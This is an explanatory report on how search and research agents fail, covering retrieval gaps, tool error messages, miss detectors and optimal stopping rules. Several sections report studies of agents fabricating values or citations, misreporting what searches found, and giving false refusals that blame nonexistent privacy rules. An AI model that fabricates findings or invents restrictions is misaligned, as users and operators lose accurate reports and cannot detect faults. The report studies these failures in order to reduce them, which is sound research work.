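Liu, Mao and colleagues ran their six agents on all 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions with the collection intact. They classified a failed run as a retrieval gap if the agent had found no document sufficient to derive the answer, and as a utilization gap otherwise. Runs that ended without an answer also counted as failures.

Retrieval gaps made up 51.6% to 64.1% of the failures for five agents and 48.0% for Kimi K2.6. Excluding unfinished runs lowers Kimi K2.6's share to 24.4%. When Kimi K2.6 answered wrongly, it had usually come across a useful document. On 200 questions with live web search, retrieval gaps accounted for 68% to 88% of errors, but in that test a language model judged whether the evidence was sufficient.

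On 366 questions where some agents found a sufficient document and others did not, the agents that found one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the rest. An agent that has not found a sufficient document therefore loses very little accuracy by abstaining, at least on questions this obscure.

A utilization gap can occur even if the agent didn't misread anything. The search tool showed at most 512 tokens of each document, so a document could count as found even if the agent never saw the decisive passage. In 43.2% of the utilization gaps for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the agent had found only some of the sufficient documents. For Kimi K2.6, 19.9% of the wrong answers closely resembled the reference answer, so a few may have been correct answers in an unexpected format. Some questions are also hard even with the right documents. When the researchers gave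 the marked documents directly to GPT-4o, it got 12.5% of the questions wrong.

Misread evidence can be hard to spot because the cited page may contain exactly what the agent reports. On questions about company accounts, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini usually identified the right company but gave a different figure from the reference. AIM ImmunoTech's loss per share, for example, was $0.12 in the company's filing but $30.92 on the web. Reverse stock splits and other changes in the number of shares can cause such differences. The checker has to confirm that the number in the reply matches the source and that the source uses the same definition and period as the question.

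### Unsupported claims in deployed research systems

Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, examined six deep-research systems first released in 2024 or 2025, five of them commercial. Of the 100 questions in their benchmark, DeepHalluBench, 50 ask for open-ended reports, 25 have short answers, and 25 are short-answer questions with a detail changed so that nothing satisfies every condition. The researchers spent about half an hour confirming that each of the last 25 had no answer.

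They split each trajectory into single claims and compared those in the system's final report with the cited documents. If a citation did not support its claim, they searched everything else the system had retrieved. They called the claim a misattribution if they found support there and a fabrication if they did not. Their definition of "fabrication" is broader than this report's because it can include true facts that the model remembered.

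| System | Fabricated claims (%) | Misattributed claims (%) | Correct on answerable questions (%) | Correct on unanswerable questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0 | 11.0 | 12 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 14.6 | 7.5 | 28 | 28 |
| Perplexity | 9.8 | 12.2 | 16 | 32 |
| Qwen | 11.5 | 11.4 | 0 | 72 |
| Grok | 15.1 | 12.6 | 24 | 8 |
| Salesforce | 10.6 | 21.4 | 0 | 80 |

The last two columns cover 25 questions each, and a system got credit if either of two runs was correct. Salesforce's high score on unanswerable questions is weak evidence that it can recognize them, because it reported no answer for 80% of all 50 short-answer questions and got none of the answerable ones right. Gemini reported no answer for 14% of the 50, and all of those questions had answers.

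These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers kept the questions on which two other agents had hallucinated most. They also come from an earlier generation of systems. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 inside the Salesforce system on 20 questions, the share of late-stage errors barely changed (43.4% and 42.7%), but this share doesn't measure how many errors there were.

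Zhan and colleagues found that in the Gemini and OpenAI systems, more than 57% of the errors that led to others occurred in the first third of the run. Liang and colleagues placed 45.9% of critical errors in the final third, but the two studies measured different things. Zhan and colleagues counted false claims that led to later claims, and an early claim leaves more time for others to follow, some of which may only repeat it. Liang and colleagues identified the one decision that established each failure, which can come as late as the choice between two final candidates. A checker should therefore trace an unsupported claim back to its origin rather than assume that the error occurred early.

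### How well readers and automated judges can do this

Checking every claim and action in a trajectory by hand is slow. In the study by Zhan and colleagues, two annotators checked about 8,800 claims and actions across 20 trajectories. Each pass took 25 to 50 hours, or one to two and a half hours per trajectory. The annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.83, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Checking one short answer takes less time because the reader can ignore claims that don't bear on it.

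The record may also leave out the agent's reasoning. Grok's web interface did not show its planning, and Liang and colleagues used only open models because they needed to see the reasoning. Without the reasoning, a reader can still compare the answer with the search results, but can only infer from the queries when the agent settled on a candidate.

Language models are fairly good at comparing a single claim with its source. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash caught all 46 claims that one annotator had marked as unsupported, and GPT-5.2 missed one. The judges' agreement was lower on claims labeled by another annotator, between 80.4% and 90.2%. *HalluHard* (2026) reports about 88% agreement between its judge and human annotators. The annotators sometimes disagreed about whether a slightly wrong reference counted as real, but they agreed that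 such references did not support the claims.

Judging a whole trajectory is harder. *trajectory-judge* (2026) added one invented sentence to otherwise sound replies from agents following a procedure. Two judges with 14 billion parameters flagged the altered replies only 16 and 18 percentage points more often than the originals. The second judge could see every step, so access to the record hardly helped. It approved a reply in which the agent claimed to have canceled a subscription, although no tool result mentioned one. A smaller judge flagged 397 of 400 runs, which makes its warnings useless.

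Stronger models still miss many errors. Liang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 audit each wrong run in three ways, one of which traces every unsupported condition back to the decision where the agent ignored it. Another pass settled disagreements. This method found the exact step the human annotator had marked in 44.9% of runs, and that step or an acceptable neighboring one in 58.7%. It got the step, the cause and the repair right in 32.3%. The model was also told beforehand that every answer was wrong, information a user's software would not have.

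An agent's search record is easier to judge once it is organized. *SearchAtlas* (Sang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to draw a graph linking each search to the later queries and answers that relied on its results. The links matched human-drawn graphs well, with an F1 score of 0.86 out of 1. The graph shows which conditions never reached the answer and which facts entered without a source.

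A score based on these signs ranked a correct run above a wrong one about 85% of the time, more often than a language model that read the raw trajectory did. Some wrong runs still scored well because the agent built a coherent case for the wrong target, and some correct runs scored badly because the agent relied on a memory that happened to be right.

Judges can also misclassify an honest failure report as a fabrication. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), a study of agents in industrial workflows, the judge sometimes labeled an agent's accurate report of a tool error as a hallucination. It helps to test a judge on honest reports of failed searches and on well-supported answers before using it on search agents, and to count how many of them it flags.

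## Making the search tool say that it found nothing

Checking a trajectory can reveal an unsupported answer, but only after the agent has given it. Agents would give fewer such answers if the search tool reported a miss instead of returning irrelevant passages. Some models respond very well to such a report, but others ignore it, and a tool that can detect its own misses is hard to build.

### Why a search tool always returns something

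A search tool returns its top few passages however bad they are, because it only ranks them against one another. Keyword search scores a passage by the words it shares with the query, with rare words counting for more. Embedding search, the other common method, uses a model to score a passage by how close its meaning is to the query's. With either method, a page on cricket can come first for "river Cheltenham" because nothing in the index matches better.

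The obvious remedy is to return nothing when the top score is below a fixed cut-off, which popular toolkits such as LangChain and LlamaIndex support. *The Magnitude Mirage* (Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026) tested this idea with 11 search methods on 28 datasets. It measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful search gets a higher top score than a randomly chosen failed one, so guessing would give 0.5. On queries that require logical reasoning to match with a document, where a passage can be on the right topic and still violate a crucial condition, the AUROC was only 0.52 to 0.61.

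The pattern of scores across the list is more informative. A passage that answers the query tends to score noticeably higher than the rest, and without one the scores tend to be close together. Measuring the gap between the first and last scores, or the spread of all the scores, raised AUROC by up to 0.16 on simpler queries. It helped less on the reasoning queries, where the embedding methods still reached at most about 0.65.

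### Five ways to report a miss

Chandradevan and colleagues kept the search method and the agents the same and varied only what the tool returned. They used 257 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries, and 300 two-step questions from HotpotQA. The agents searched an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages and answered every question twice, once with the supporting passages in the index and once without them. Each agent could search up to eight times, and the tool normally returned five passages.

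In the main experiment, the software had a record of which questions were missing their passages, so it never reported a miss by mistake. The experiment could therefore test how the agent responded to a reported miss separately from the problem of detecting one. The tool's description did not cover the possibility that a search could return no passages, but the system prompt always allowed the agent to answer "unknown".

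Three agents responded strongly: Claude Haiku 4.5 and two open models from Alibaba, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. The table gives their average abstention rate on the unanswerable questions.

| What the tool returned | Abstention (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary passages | 24.4 |
| Ordinary passages under a warning that they may be irrelevant | 29.2 |
| An empty list | 79.4 |
| A bare status code, "NULL_RESULT" | 79.5 |
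| The code and an explanation that the search found nothing reliable and the index may lack the information | 83.7 |
| The code, the explanation and advice to try another query or answer "unknown" | 92.5 |

With the explanation, wrong answers fell from 64.5% to 10.5%, so the extra abstentions mostly replaced errors. Instructing the model in the system prompt to answer "unknown" when it lacked supporting evidence had a much smaller effect, raising abstention only to 32.3% with ordinary passages.

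The warning probably failed because the agent could still see the passages. When the tool returned ordinary passages, 65% of the agents' wrong answers copied a phrase from an irrelevant passage. Showing Qwen3-8B the search scores didn't help either. A tool that detects that its search has failed should therefore withhold the passages.

The agents differed widely, which the averages don't show. With the explanation, both Qwen models abstained on more than 90% of the questions in each set, but Haiku abstained on only 34.2% of the Natural Questions set. Adding the advice raised that to 69.6%. The advice also reduced the number of searches. On the two-step questions, Qwen3-8B averaged 1.4 searches with ordinary passages, 4.1 with the explanation and 1.7 with the explanation and advice.

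An empty list worked as well as the status code here, but it can be ambiguous when a search uses filters. The database may contain no matching records, or the filter may be invalid, as in the "vice_president" search. Li and colleagues examined 94 runs that ended with zero records after such a query. The agent told the user that nothing existed in 41% of these runs and invented a figure in 12%. Agents tried another value in only 11 runs, and none of those attempts found records.

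Li and colleagues recommend that a search tool return different messages for "no matches" and "filter not supported", and that its machine-readable description list the accepted values. For one filter, listing the values reduced failures from 88 of 88 calls to none of 89. The researchers disclose an affiliation with the company whose service they used to reach the databases, but the comparison is easy to repeat.

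### Advice that the agent can follow

Advice in a tool's message can make an agent perform worse if the agent cannot follow it. Xu and Wu (2026) tested this in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, using five OpenAI models that could act only by calling tools. When a login had expired, the models recovered in 82% of runs if the message gave only the cause. Adding a terminal command, which they could not run, lowered this to 45%. The recovery rate of GPT-6 Astra, the largest of the GPT-6 models tested, fell from 75% to 6%, although it had a login tool.

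An explanation can also make an agent stop too soon. When a service temporarily refused a call because it had received too many requests, the models recovered in 59% of runs if the error message was "Operation failed" but in only 5% if the message stated the real cause. Recovery rose to 88% when the message named the call to repeat.

The same problem could arise with a search tool, although these were not search tasks. If the server is briefly down, the message should tell the agent to repeat the search. If the index has no answer, the message should suggest another source, if the agent can reach one. But a message that the index may lack the information could discourage an agent from rewording a bad query.

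### Agents that answered anyway

*Search-R1* abstained on fewer than 1% of the unanswerable questions even with the explanation, and about 94% of its answers were wrong. It searched more often after the tool reported finding nothing, but in 72% of the runs that ended in a wrong answer, its reasoning described a finding that was not in any of the search results. Its training had never rewarded it for answering "unknown".

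Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 also kept answering. The explanation raised their average abstention rate from 1.4% to 3.2%. They answered from memory, and were right on 39% of the questions and wrong on 43%. The system prompt had more effect on them, raising abstention to 17.3%.

For Opus 5.5, however, the system prompt mostly suppressed correct answers. Averaged over the two sets, its correct answers from memory fell by about 16 percentage points and its wrong answers by only four. That may suit a user who needs a source for every answer, but someone who only wants the fact loses more than they gain.

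Chandradevan and colleagues recommend putting the instruction to abstain in the tool's message for Qwen and Haiku, and in the system prompt for the two newer Claude models. They tested the two placements together only on the Qwen models.

Their questions concern public facts that a large model may remember. A model searching a company's private documents would remember less of the relevant information, so the Claude results may not apply there. The scoring also compared answers with reference strings, so it can mark a correct answer wrong because it is worded differently. The absolute error rates are probably too high as a result, but this problem should affect the comparisons between messages less.

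### Detecting a miss

A real tool has to estimate from its results whether the search missed. It will sometimes report a miss when it has found the answer, which Chandradevan and colleagues call a false refusal. They tried several detectors, including these three:

- A small statistical model looks at 14 features of the keyword scores, such as the gap between the first score and later ones.
- A cross-encoder, a model that reads the query and a passage together, rates each passage. The tool reports a miss if the best rating is below a cut-off.
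- A language model judges whether each passage could support an answer. The tool drops the passages that fail and reports a miss if none remain.

The researchers set the first two so that at most 5% of answerable questions in a separate sample would get a false refusal. They also tried the cross-encoder with a 10% limit. The language-model judge had no such limit.

Suppose Qwen3-8B is given 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable questions like those from Natural Questions. A question counts as having a reported miss if at least one of its searches produced the message. At the rates measured in the study, the results would be roughly as follows.

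| Detector | Unanswerable questions with a reported miss | Unanswerable questions on which the agent abstains | Answerable questions with a false refusal | Answerable questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15 | 0 | 32 |
| Score features | 16 | 26 | 5 | 31 |
| Cross-encoder, 5% limit | 26 | 29 | 4 | 32 |
| Cross-encoder, 10% limit | 46 | 45 | 8 | 31 |
| Language-model judge | 61 | 54 | 28 | 30 |
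| Perfect detector | 100 | 91 | 0 | 32 |

With the 10% limit, the cross-encoder reports a miss on 54 questions, and eight of those reports are false. The agent abstains on 30 more unanswerable questions than it would without a detector, and loses about one correct answer. The language-model judge adds another nine useful abstentions but also 20 more false refusals.

Qwen3-8B lost few correct answers partly because it would have got most of the answerable questions wrong anyway. A more accurate agent can lose more correct answers. With the language-model judge, Haiku's accuracy on the answerable two-step questions fell from 54.0% to 45.3%.

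The even split between answerable and unanswerable questions also makes the detectors look more reliable than they would if fewer questions were unanswerable. If only 20 of the 200 questions were unanswerable, the cross-encoder with the 10% limit would correctly report about nine misses but give about 15 false refusals. A builder needs to know roughly how often searches fail before choosing a limit.

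A false-refusal limit set for one agent may not hold for another. The cut-offs were chosen using Qwen3-8B's queries. When Haiku used the score-feature detector on Natural Questions, 13.6% of answerable questions got a false refusal, rather than the intended 5%. Haiku searches about four times per question, which gives the detector more chances to make a mistake.

Chandradevan and colleagues conclude that the detector is the main limitation for agents that heed the message. This fits Qwen3-8B, which usually searches once or twice, better than it fits Haiku. On the two-step questions, the cross-encoder with the 10% limit reported at least one miss for 85% of the unanswerable questions, but Haiku's abstention rate rose only from 40.7% to 45.0%. When every search reported a miss, Haiku abstained 80.3% of the time. Haiku made more than six searches per question, so a single reported miss probably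 had little effect among several lists of ordinary passages.

Detectors can do better when they are trained on examples from the collection being searched. Veselý, Průšek and Franc (2026), in *Your Retriever Already Knows*, trained one mainly on the shape of the score list. It reached an average AUROC of 0.856 across eight subject areas, but fell to 0.706 on subject areas missing from its training data. It took two milliseconds per query. A language model that read the retrieved pages took 6.3 seconds and reached 0.649, partly because it was too confident when the search had failed. The researchers tested only one such model, with its reasoning switched off, so a stronger one might do better.

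Faulty labels can undermine both the training and the scoring of a detector. Many datasets count a search as a miss if it returns none of the passages that annotators marked as relevant, but an unmarked passage may also contain the answer. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026) used a language model to check these supposed misses, and found that 68% of them lacked sufficient evidence with a simple keyword search, but only 10% did with the strongest search method. Training a detector to treat the other 90% as misses would teach it to reject good results.

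### When a tool returns an unusable value

Some failures can be identified without a detector, because a server that times out can return an error status. Sethi and colleagues tested how much this status matters. Their 1,024 test items are requests for exact values from invented company systems, such as an account balance or a stock level, and cover eight types of tool failure. The main results come from 688 of these items.

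They sorted the replies into four categories. The examples show replies to a request for a bank balance when the tool has returned "#Zx!!".

| Label | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Honest report | Withholds the value and gives the real reason | "The account service returned something unreadable." |
| Unfaithful refusal | Withholds the value and gives a false reason | "I am not able to access account balances." |
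| Hedged | Gives a value with a warning | "It may be #Zx!!, but that looks corrupted." |
| Fabrication | Gives a value without a warning | "The current balance is $4,182.30." |

Repeating "#Zx!!" as the balance also counts as fabrication, and so does treating missing data as zero.

The main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, released by Google in 2025. Its system prompt told it to base its answer on the value the tool returned. Each row of the table covers 86 items.

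| Status returned by the tool | Content | Dishonest replies: fabrications and unfaithful refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Server error | 0.0 |
| Error | Timeout | 0.0 |
| OK | Value blacked out | 45.3 |
| OK | Value garbled | 23.3 |
| OK | Value out of date or unavailable | 18.6 |
| OK | Required field missing | 14.0 |
| OK | No data | 8.1 |
| OK | Response cut off before the value | 3.5 |

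With a neutral prompt, the rate in the two error rows rose only to 1.2%. The worst results came when text, even useless text, appeared in place of the value. Overall, 14.10% of replies were dishonest, almost all of them fabrications.

Unfaithful refusals were rare in one study, but a system prompt can make them more common. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Singh (2026) gave four models from OpenAI and Meta tools that returned empty or malformed data. With a neutral prompt, one of 396 replies blamed a rule or limit that did not exist. When the prompt also told the models to protect privacy and confidential information, 15 of 380 did. Nine of the 15 concerned medical records. One told a user that privacy rules prevented access to a patient's allergy history, when in fact the lookup had failed. A user given this explanation has no reason to report a fault, and the operator may mistake it for a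 proper refusal.

Singh also labeled 56.6% of the replies under the neutral prompt as fabrications, but that category includes replies such as "no transactions found" after an empty result. If the tool works, an empty list may mean that there were no transactions. A clear error status would let both the agent and the person scoring it distinguish a failed search from one that found nothing.

### Requiring the agent to report the status

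A builder who can't change the tool can require the agent to judge the tool's result. Sethi and colleagues told the model to begin each reply with a line stating whether retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED", and to count empty, blacked-out and unreadable values as failures. Dishonest replies fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. 92 items improved and one got worse.

Telling the model to check the value, without giving it a failure state to report, lowered the rate only to 6.54%. The researchers conclude that the model needs an explicit alternative to answering. The status line also helped when they added it to the standard prompts of three agent toolkits, but less completely. With CrewAI's prompt, for example, the rate fell from 28.29% to 6.09%.

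More than 99% of the replies in which the model wrote "FAILED" were honest reports, but nearly half of those without a status line were fabrications. The harness could therefore use a simple program to hold back any reply that lacks the line.

The study's main weakness is that every tool call failed. The 0.87% therefore doesn't measure how often the instruction would make the model reject a good value, and the instruction still needs to be tested on the same requests with working tools. Most of the results come from one model. The judge was a larger model from the same family, and a person checked only 30 of its labels.

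A search agent also has a harder judgment to make, because an irrelevant passage is harder to recognize than an invalid bank balance such as "#Zx!!". In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) gave three small models five passages and required them to fill in a field with "answer" or "abstain". When told to abstain if the passages were insufficient, the models answered at most 3% of the questions whose supporting passages were missing. But they answered 41.6% when one passage had been altered to support a wrong answer. This setting is simpler than a search loop because the models could not search again, but a required field still does little good when the evidence looks sound.

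### When the tool returns only part of the data

Truncated responses caused the fewest problems of the silent failures in Sethi and colleagues' test, because the requested value was plainly missing. But they caused the most problems in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026), where the tool could return half of a table with no sign that the rest was missing. An agent that added up those rows would report revenue of $32,000 when the full table gave $48,750.

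Four agents attempted 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server. Each task had another route to the answer if a tool failed. Across 2,100 runs with nine kinds of fault, the agents asserted a wrong or unsupported answer in 17.3%. The rate was 38.3% when the data was partial and 15.3% when the system denied access to a file. In 78.1% of the runs with denied access, the agent acknowledged that it had failed.

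To check that the content of the tool's response caused this difference, the study changed only that content and kept the task and the point of failure fixed.

| Tool's response | Correct (%) | Fabricated (%) | Honest failure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 42.0 | 35.2 | 22.8 |
| Valid but empty result | 55.6 | 19.8 | 24.7 |
| Message that the data is unavailable | 60.5 | 16.0 | 23.5 |

The clear message reduced fabrication by more than half and led to more correct answers, presumably because agents looked for another source. Agents admitted failure about as often as they did without it. A clear failure message can therefore help an agent either finish the task or abstain.

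An instruction not to invent data lowered fabrication after a denial from about 15% to 6%, but it didn't help with partial data (38% before and 40% after), because the agents could not report a problem they hadn't noticed. Similarly, in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, agents treated a result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error but only 58.8% with a plausible wrong value, and telling them to check each result made no clear difference. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials without a fault, so some of the 58.8% may have been false alarms.

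Kaynar and colleagues also added a stronger model to supervise the agent and code to check the agent's answer against the tool outputs. Overall fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%, but with partial data it fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The supervisor intervened only after a visible error, and it never did so in 224 of the 324 partial-data runs. The code also could not catch the error when the agent had correctly added up the rows it received.

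These figures include ordinary mistakes, because the researchers counted any wrong value as a fabrication. But the partial-data fault left the output unchanged in 84 of the 307 runs in which it was triggered, so the 38.3% may understate the danger of data that really is incomplete. A search tool that shows only part of a document or result list could reduce this risk by stating how much it left out, for example "50 of 312 records", so the agent can see that the data is incomplete. Kaynar and colleagues did not test such a notice.

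## Calculating when another search is no longer worth its cost

Even when a search tool reports its misses, the agent has to decide how many to accept before it stops searching. Another query is worth making if its chance of success times the value of the answer exceeds its cost. Each miss lowers that chance by an amount that follows from elementary probability.

### The chance that the answer is still there

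Suppose an agent is looking for Cheltenham's river in a copy of Wikipedia. Let *p* be the chance, before any search, that the source contains the answer, and *d* the chance that a single query finds it if it is there. For now, assume that *d* doesn't depend on the results of earlier queries, and that the agent always recognizes the answer when it appears.

Take *p* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.4, and imagine 1,000 such questions. The source contains the answer to 800 of them, and the first query finds 320. Of the 680 misses, 480 still have an answer to find, or 71%. After five misses, 62 of the remaining questions have an answer in the source and 200 do not, so the chance has dropped to 62 in 262, or 0.24. After *n* misses,

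chance that the source contains the answer = *p*(1 − *d*)ⁿ / [*p*(1 − *d*)ⁿ + 1 − *p*]

The numerator is the probability that the answer is there and all *n* queries missed it. The denominator is that probability plus the probability that the answer isn't there.

### The value of the next query

The chance that the next query succeeds is this result times *d*. After five misses, it is 0.4 × 0.24, or about 0.095. Ross (1968), in *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop*, proved that a searcher should not stop while this chance times the reward for success exceeds the cost of a search. With a single source and a constant *d*, the searcher should stop as soon as that product falls below the cost, because the chance shrinks with each further miss.

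Suppose finding the answer is worth 1, abstaining is worth 0, and each query costs 0.05. After six misses, the next query has a 0.063 chance of success, so it is worth making. After seven, the chance is 0.040, and the agent should stop. Zhang and colleagues stated the same query cost in one of their prompts, but it seldom led their agents to stop because of the evidence.

The table changes one quantity at a time.

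| Change from the example | Stop after this many misses | Chance that the answer is still there |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 0.10 |
| A query costs 0.10 | 5 | 0.24 |
| A query costs 0.01 | 10 | 0.02 |
| *p* = 0.5 | 4 | 0.11 |
| *p* = 0.95 | 10 | 0.10 |
| *d* = 0.7 | 4 | 0.03 |
| *d* = 0.2 | 12 | 0.22 |

An agent with a weaker search tool should run more queries, because each miss is weaker evidence that the answer is absent. But if *d* is below about 0.06, even the first query is not worth running.

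The value of success is the difference in value between finding the answer and stopping without it. Ross showed that a penalty for stopping without the answer has the same effect as adding that amount to the reward for finding it. If the penalty for abstaining is 0.5, perhaps because the user must then look up the river themselves, the agent should accept eight misses instead of seven.

An agent may also be able to ask a person instead of searching. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) applies the same formula to an agent that lacks information and can either search old records or ask its user. In the paper's example, *p* is 0.6, *d* is 0.5 and a search costs 0.1. A successful search saves the user the effort of answering, worth 1, and saves the task an expected wait, worth 2. After asking, the agent should keep searching while it waits for a reply, stopping once five searches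 have failed. It should ask at once if interrupting the user costs 1.5 or less, but only after three failed searches if the interruption costs 8.

### Answers that no query can reach

The formula so far wrongly implies that enough misses will make the answer's absence almost certain. The passage may be in the index in a form that the search tool never returns, such as a scanned map with no text. Suppose the tool cannot reach one in five of the answers that are in the index. Before any search, there is a 0.64 chance that the answer is present and reachable, a 0.16 chance that it is present but unreachable, and a 0.20 chance that it is absent. Each miss lowers the first probability and raises the other two in proportion.

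| Misses so far | Answer present, if all are reachable | Next query succeeds | Answer present, if one in five is unreachable | Next query succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.320 | 0.80 | 0.256 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.282 | 0.73 | 0.206 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.236 | 0.66 | 0.156 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.185 | 0.60 | 0.111 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.137 | 0.55 | 0.075 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.095 | 0.51 | 0.049 |
| 6 | 0.16 | 0.063 | 0.49 | 0.031 |
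| 7 | 0.10 | 0.040 | 0.47 | 0.019 |

Another search is now no longer worthwhile after five misses instead of seven, yet the chance that the source contains the answer is still about 0.51, and it never drops below 0.44 however long the agent searches. An agent can therefore be right to stop even when it has too little evidence to say that no answer exists. Even if it could show that its copy of Wikipedia doesn't mention the river, another source, such as a map, might.

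Mathematicians have studied this problem since the 1960s. *Optimal Stopping in a Discrete Search Problem*, for example, includes an "unsearchable" location that may contain the object. One real case is the search for Air France Flight 447, which disappeared over the Atlantic in June 2009. Ships listened for the locator beacons on its two flight recorders and heard nothing, and later sonar searches elsewhere also failed. Stone, Keller and colleagues then mapped where the wreck might be, as they describe in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (2014). They started with a probability for each location, multiplied it by the chance that the searches so far would have missed a wreck there, and rescaled the results to add up to 1. This is the formula above applied to thousands of places at once, and it is the core of Bayesian search theory.

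The analysts had to decide how strongly the silence counted against the area the ships had covered. Stone and colleagues put the chance that a beacon had survived the crash at 0.8, and the chance that a passing ship would hear a working one at 0.9. If the two beacons survived or failed independently, the ships had a 0.92 chance of hearing at least one. If both survived or failed together, the chance was 0.72. The analysts settled on 0.77, and because they doubted the beacons, they also drew a map that ignored the listening search. In 2011 a week of searching found the wreck in an area that the ships had covered thoroughly. Both beacons had probably failed, in which case listening could not have found the wreck, just as an agent can't find the river with a tool that can't read the map.

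Aircraft had looked for floating debris for almost six days before finding any, so Stone and colleagues also assigned a 0.7 probability that this search had been ineffective for some unknown reason. A builder can similarly reserve part of *p* for answers that the tool will never return.

### Rewording the query and changing the source

The formula treats each query as an independent attempt, but a reworded query often repeats the previous search. "River Cheltenham" and "which river flows through Cheltenham" may return the same five pages about cricket. If three queries return identical results, they count as one miss, and the chance that the answer is there is 0.71, not 0.46. A fourth rewording is also less likely to succeed than *d* implies. As with unreachable answers, the agent has less reason both to continue and to conclude that the answer is absent.

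Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ITER*, measured this overlap in 26,482 trajectories from the research agent Tongyi-DeepResearch, whose search tool returned ten documents at a time. On average, 7.6 documents were new at the second search, 6.6 at the third, and 3.9 from the eighth onward. To collect more varied training data, the researchers built a version of the tool that returns ten unseen documents and lists repeated ones separately. This should make later queries more like fresh attempts, although lower-ranked documents may be less relevant.

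Agents that repeat their searches also tend to be less accurate. Across the six agents that Liu, Mao and colleagues studied, the share of consecutive queries that were nearly identical had a rank correlation of −0.83 with accuracy. Six agents is a small sample, and weak agents may repeat queries because they are already stuck.

Switching to another source avoids much of this overlap. Suppose the agent can also search a gazetteer at the same cost per query, with a 0.5 chance that it contains the river and the same *d* of 0.4. The first gazetteer query has a 0.20 chance of success. After three misses in Wikipedia, another query there has a 0.185 chance, so the agent should try the gazetteer, even though another Wikipedia query would still be worth its cost. If the gazetteer query misses too, the chance for the next one falls to 0.15 and the agent should return to Wikipedia. The agent should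 choose the source with the higher chance of success per unit of cost, so if a gazetteer query costs twice as much, it should switch only after five misses in Wikipedia.

This calculation assumes that a miss in one source doesn't change the chance of finding the fact in the other. In Ross's model, the object is in exactly one of several boxes, so a miss in one makes the others more likely to contain it. With obscure facts, a miss in Wikipedia may instead make the gazetteer less likely to contain the fact.

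With several sources, an agent that looks only one query ahead can stop too soon. In one of Ross's examples, an object is in one of two boxes, with probability 0.4 for the first and 0.6 for the second. Each search costs 50, and finding the object earns 100. If the object is in the first box, a search there always finds it, while a search of the second box finds an object there 65% of the time. A single search earns 40 on average in the first box and 39 in the second, so neither covers its cost. But searching the first box once and then, if it is empty, the second up to twice makes an average profit of about 2, because an empty first box proves that the object is in the second. *Optimal Stopping in a Discrete Search Problem* shows that, if the penalty for failure satisfies a certain condition, the searcher needs to look ahead only as many searches as there are locations.

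### When misses are evidence of absence

An agent deciding whether to stop searching may also need to decide whether the answer is absent. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) presents a method for choosing between two hypotheses as evidence arrives. After each observation, the tester divides the probability of the results under one hypothesis by their probability under the other, and stops when this ratio crosses an upper or a lower limit. The limits depend on the error rates the tester will accept. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

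In the search example, the two hypotheses are that the source contains the answer and that it doesn't. Each miss multiplies the ratio by 1 − *d*, or 0.6. After six misses the ratio is 0.047, so a tester willing to overlook 5% of answers that are in the source can declare the answer absent.

This 0.047 is the chance of six misses if the answer is present. The chance that the answer is present after six misses is higher, at 0.16, because the source was so likely to contain it in the first place. It takes nine misses to bring that second probability below 0.05. If one present answer in five is unreachable, six misses occur 24% of the time when the answer is there, and no number of queries can bring this below 20%. An agent using this test could then never declare the answer absent at the 5% level.

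Philosophers discuss the same issue under the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". The slogan is false under the formula if taken literally, because a miss lowers the chance that the answer is there whenever *d* is above zero. The size of the drop depends on how likely the search was to find the answer if there was one. With *d* = 0.4, one miss lowers the chance from 0.80 to 0.71, while with *d* = 0.02 it lowers it only to 0.797.

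*The epistemology of absence based inference* discusses this idea using the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's notion of "epistemic coverage". A fact's absence from a source is informative if the source would probably have included the fact had it been true. A full list of Vaughan Williams's operas has good coverage, so if none is based on the *Mahabharata*, he probably didn't write one. Five pages about cricket have almost no coverage of rivers, so the absence of a fact about a river from those pages is almost no evidence against it.

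The philosopher Brewer argues that treating missing evidence as evidence of absence can be justified on practical grounds, because it gives scientists a framework for investigating related assumptions. An agent that suspects its index lacks the river could check the assumption behind that suspicion by searching for the river in another English town. If that search fails too, the problem probably lies in the index's coverage of rivers or in the tool. This practical benefit is a good reason to consider the hypothesis that the answer is absent, but not to report it to the user as a finding.

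### Stopping rules in systematic reviews

Researchers who write systematic reviews try to find all the studies on a question, and they also have to decide when to stop searching. In technology-assisted review, software ranks thousands of documents and people read them roughly in order of predicted relevance. Most stopping rules aim for a target recall, meaning reviewers stop once they have probably found a certain share of all relevant documents.

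The simplest way is to estimate the total from a random sample. If 4 of 200 sampled documents are relevant, a collection of 10,000 should contain about 200 relevant ones, and the reviewers stop when they have found that many. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) calls this countdown method "seriously flawed". The method ignores sampling error. If the collection contains 150 relevant documents, the reviewers will read all 10,000 without reaching their target. If it contains 250, they will stop with 50 missing.

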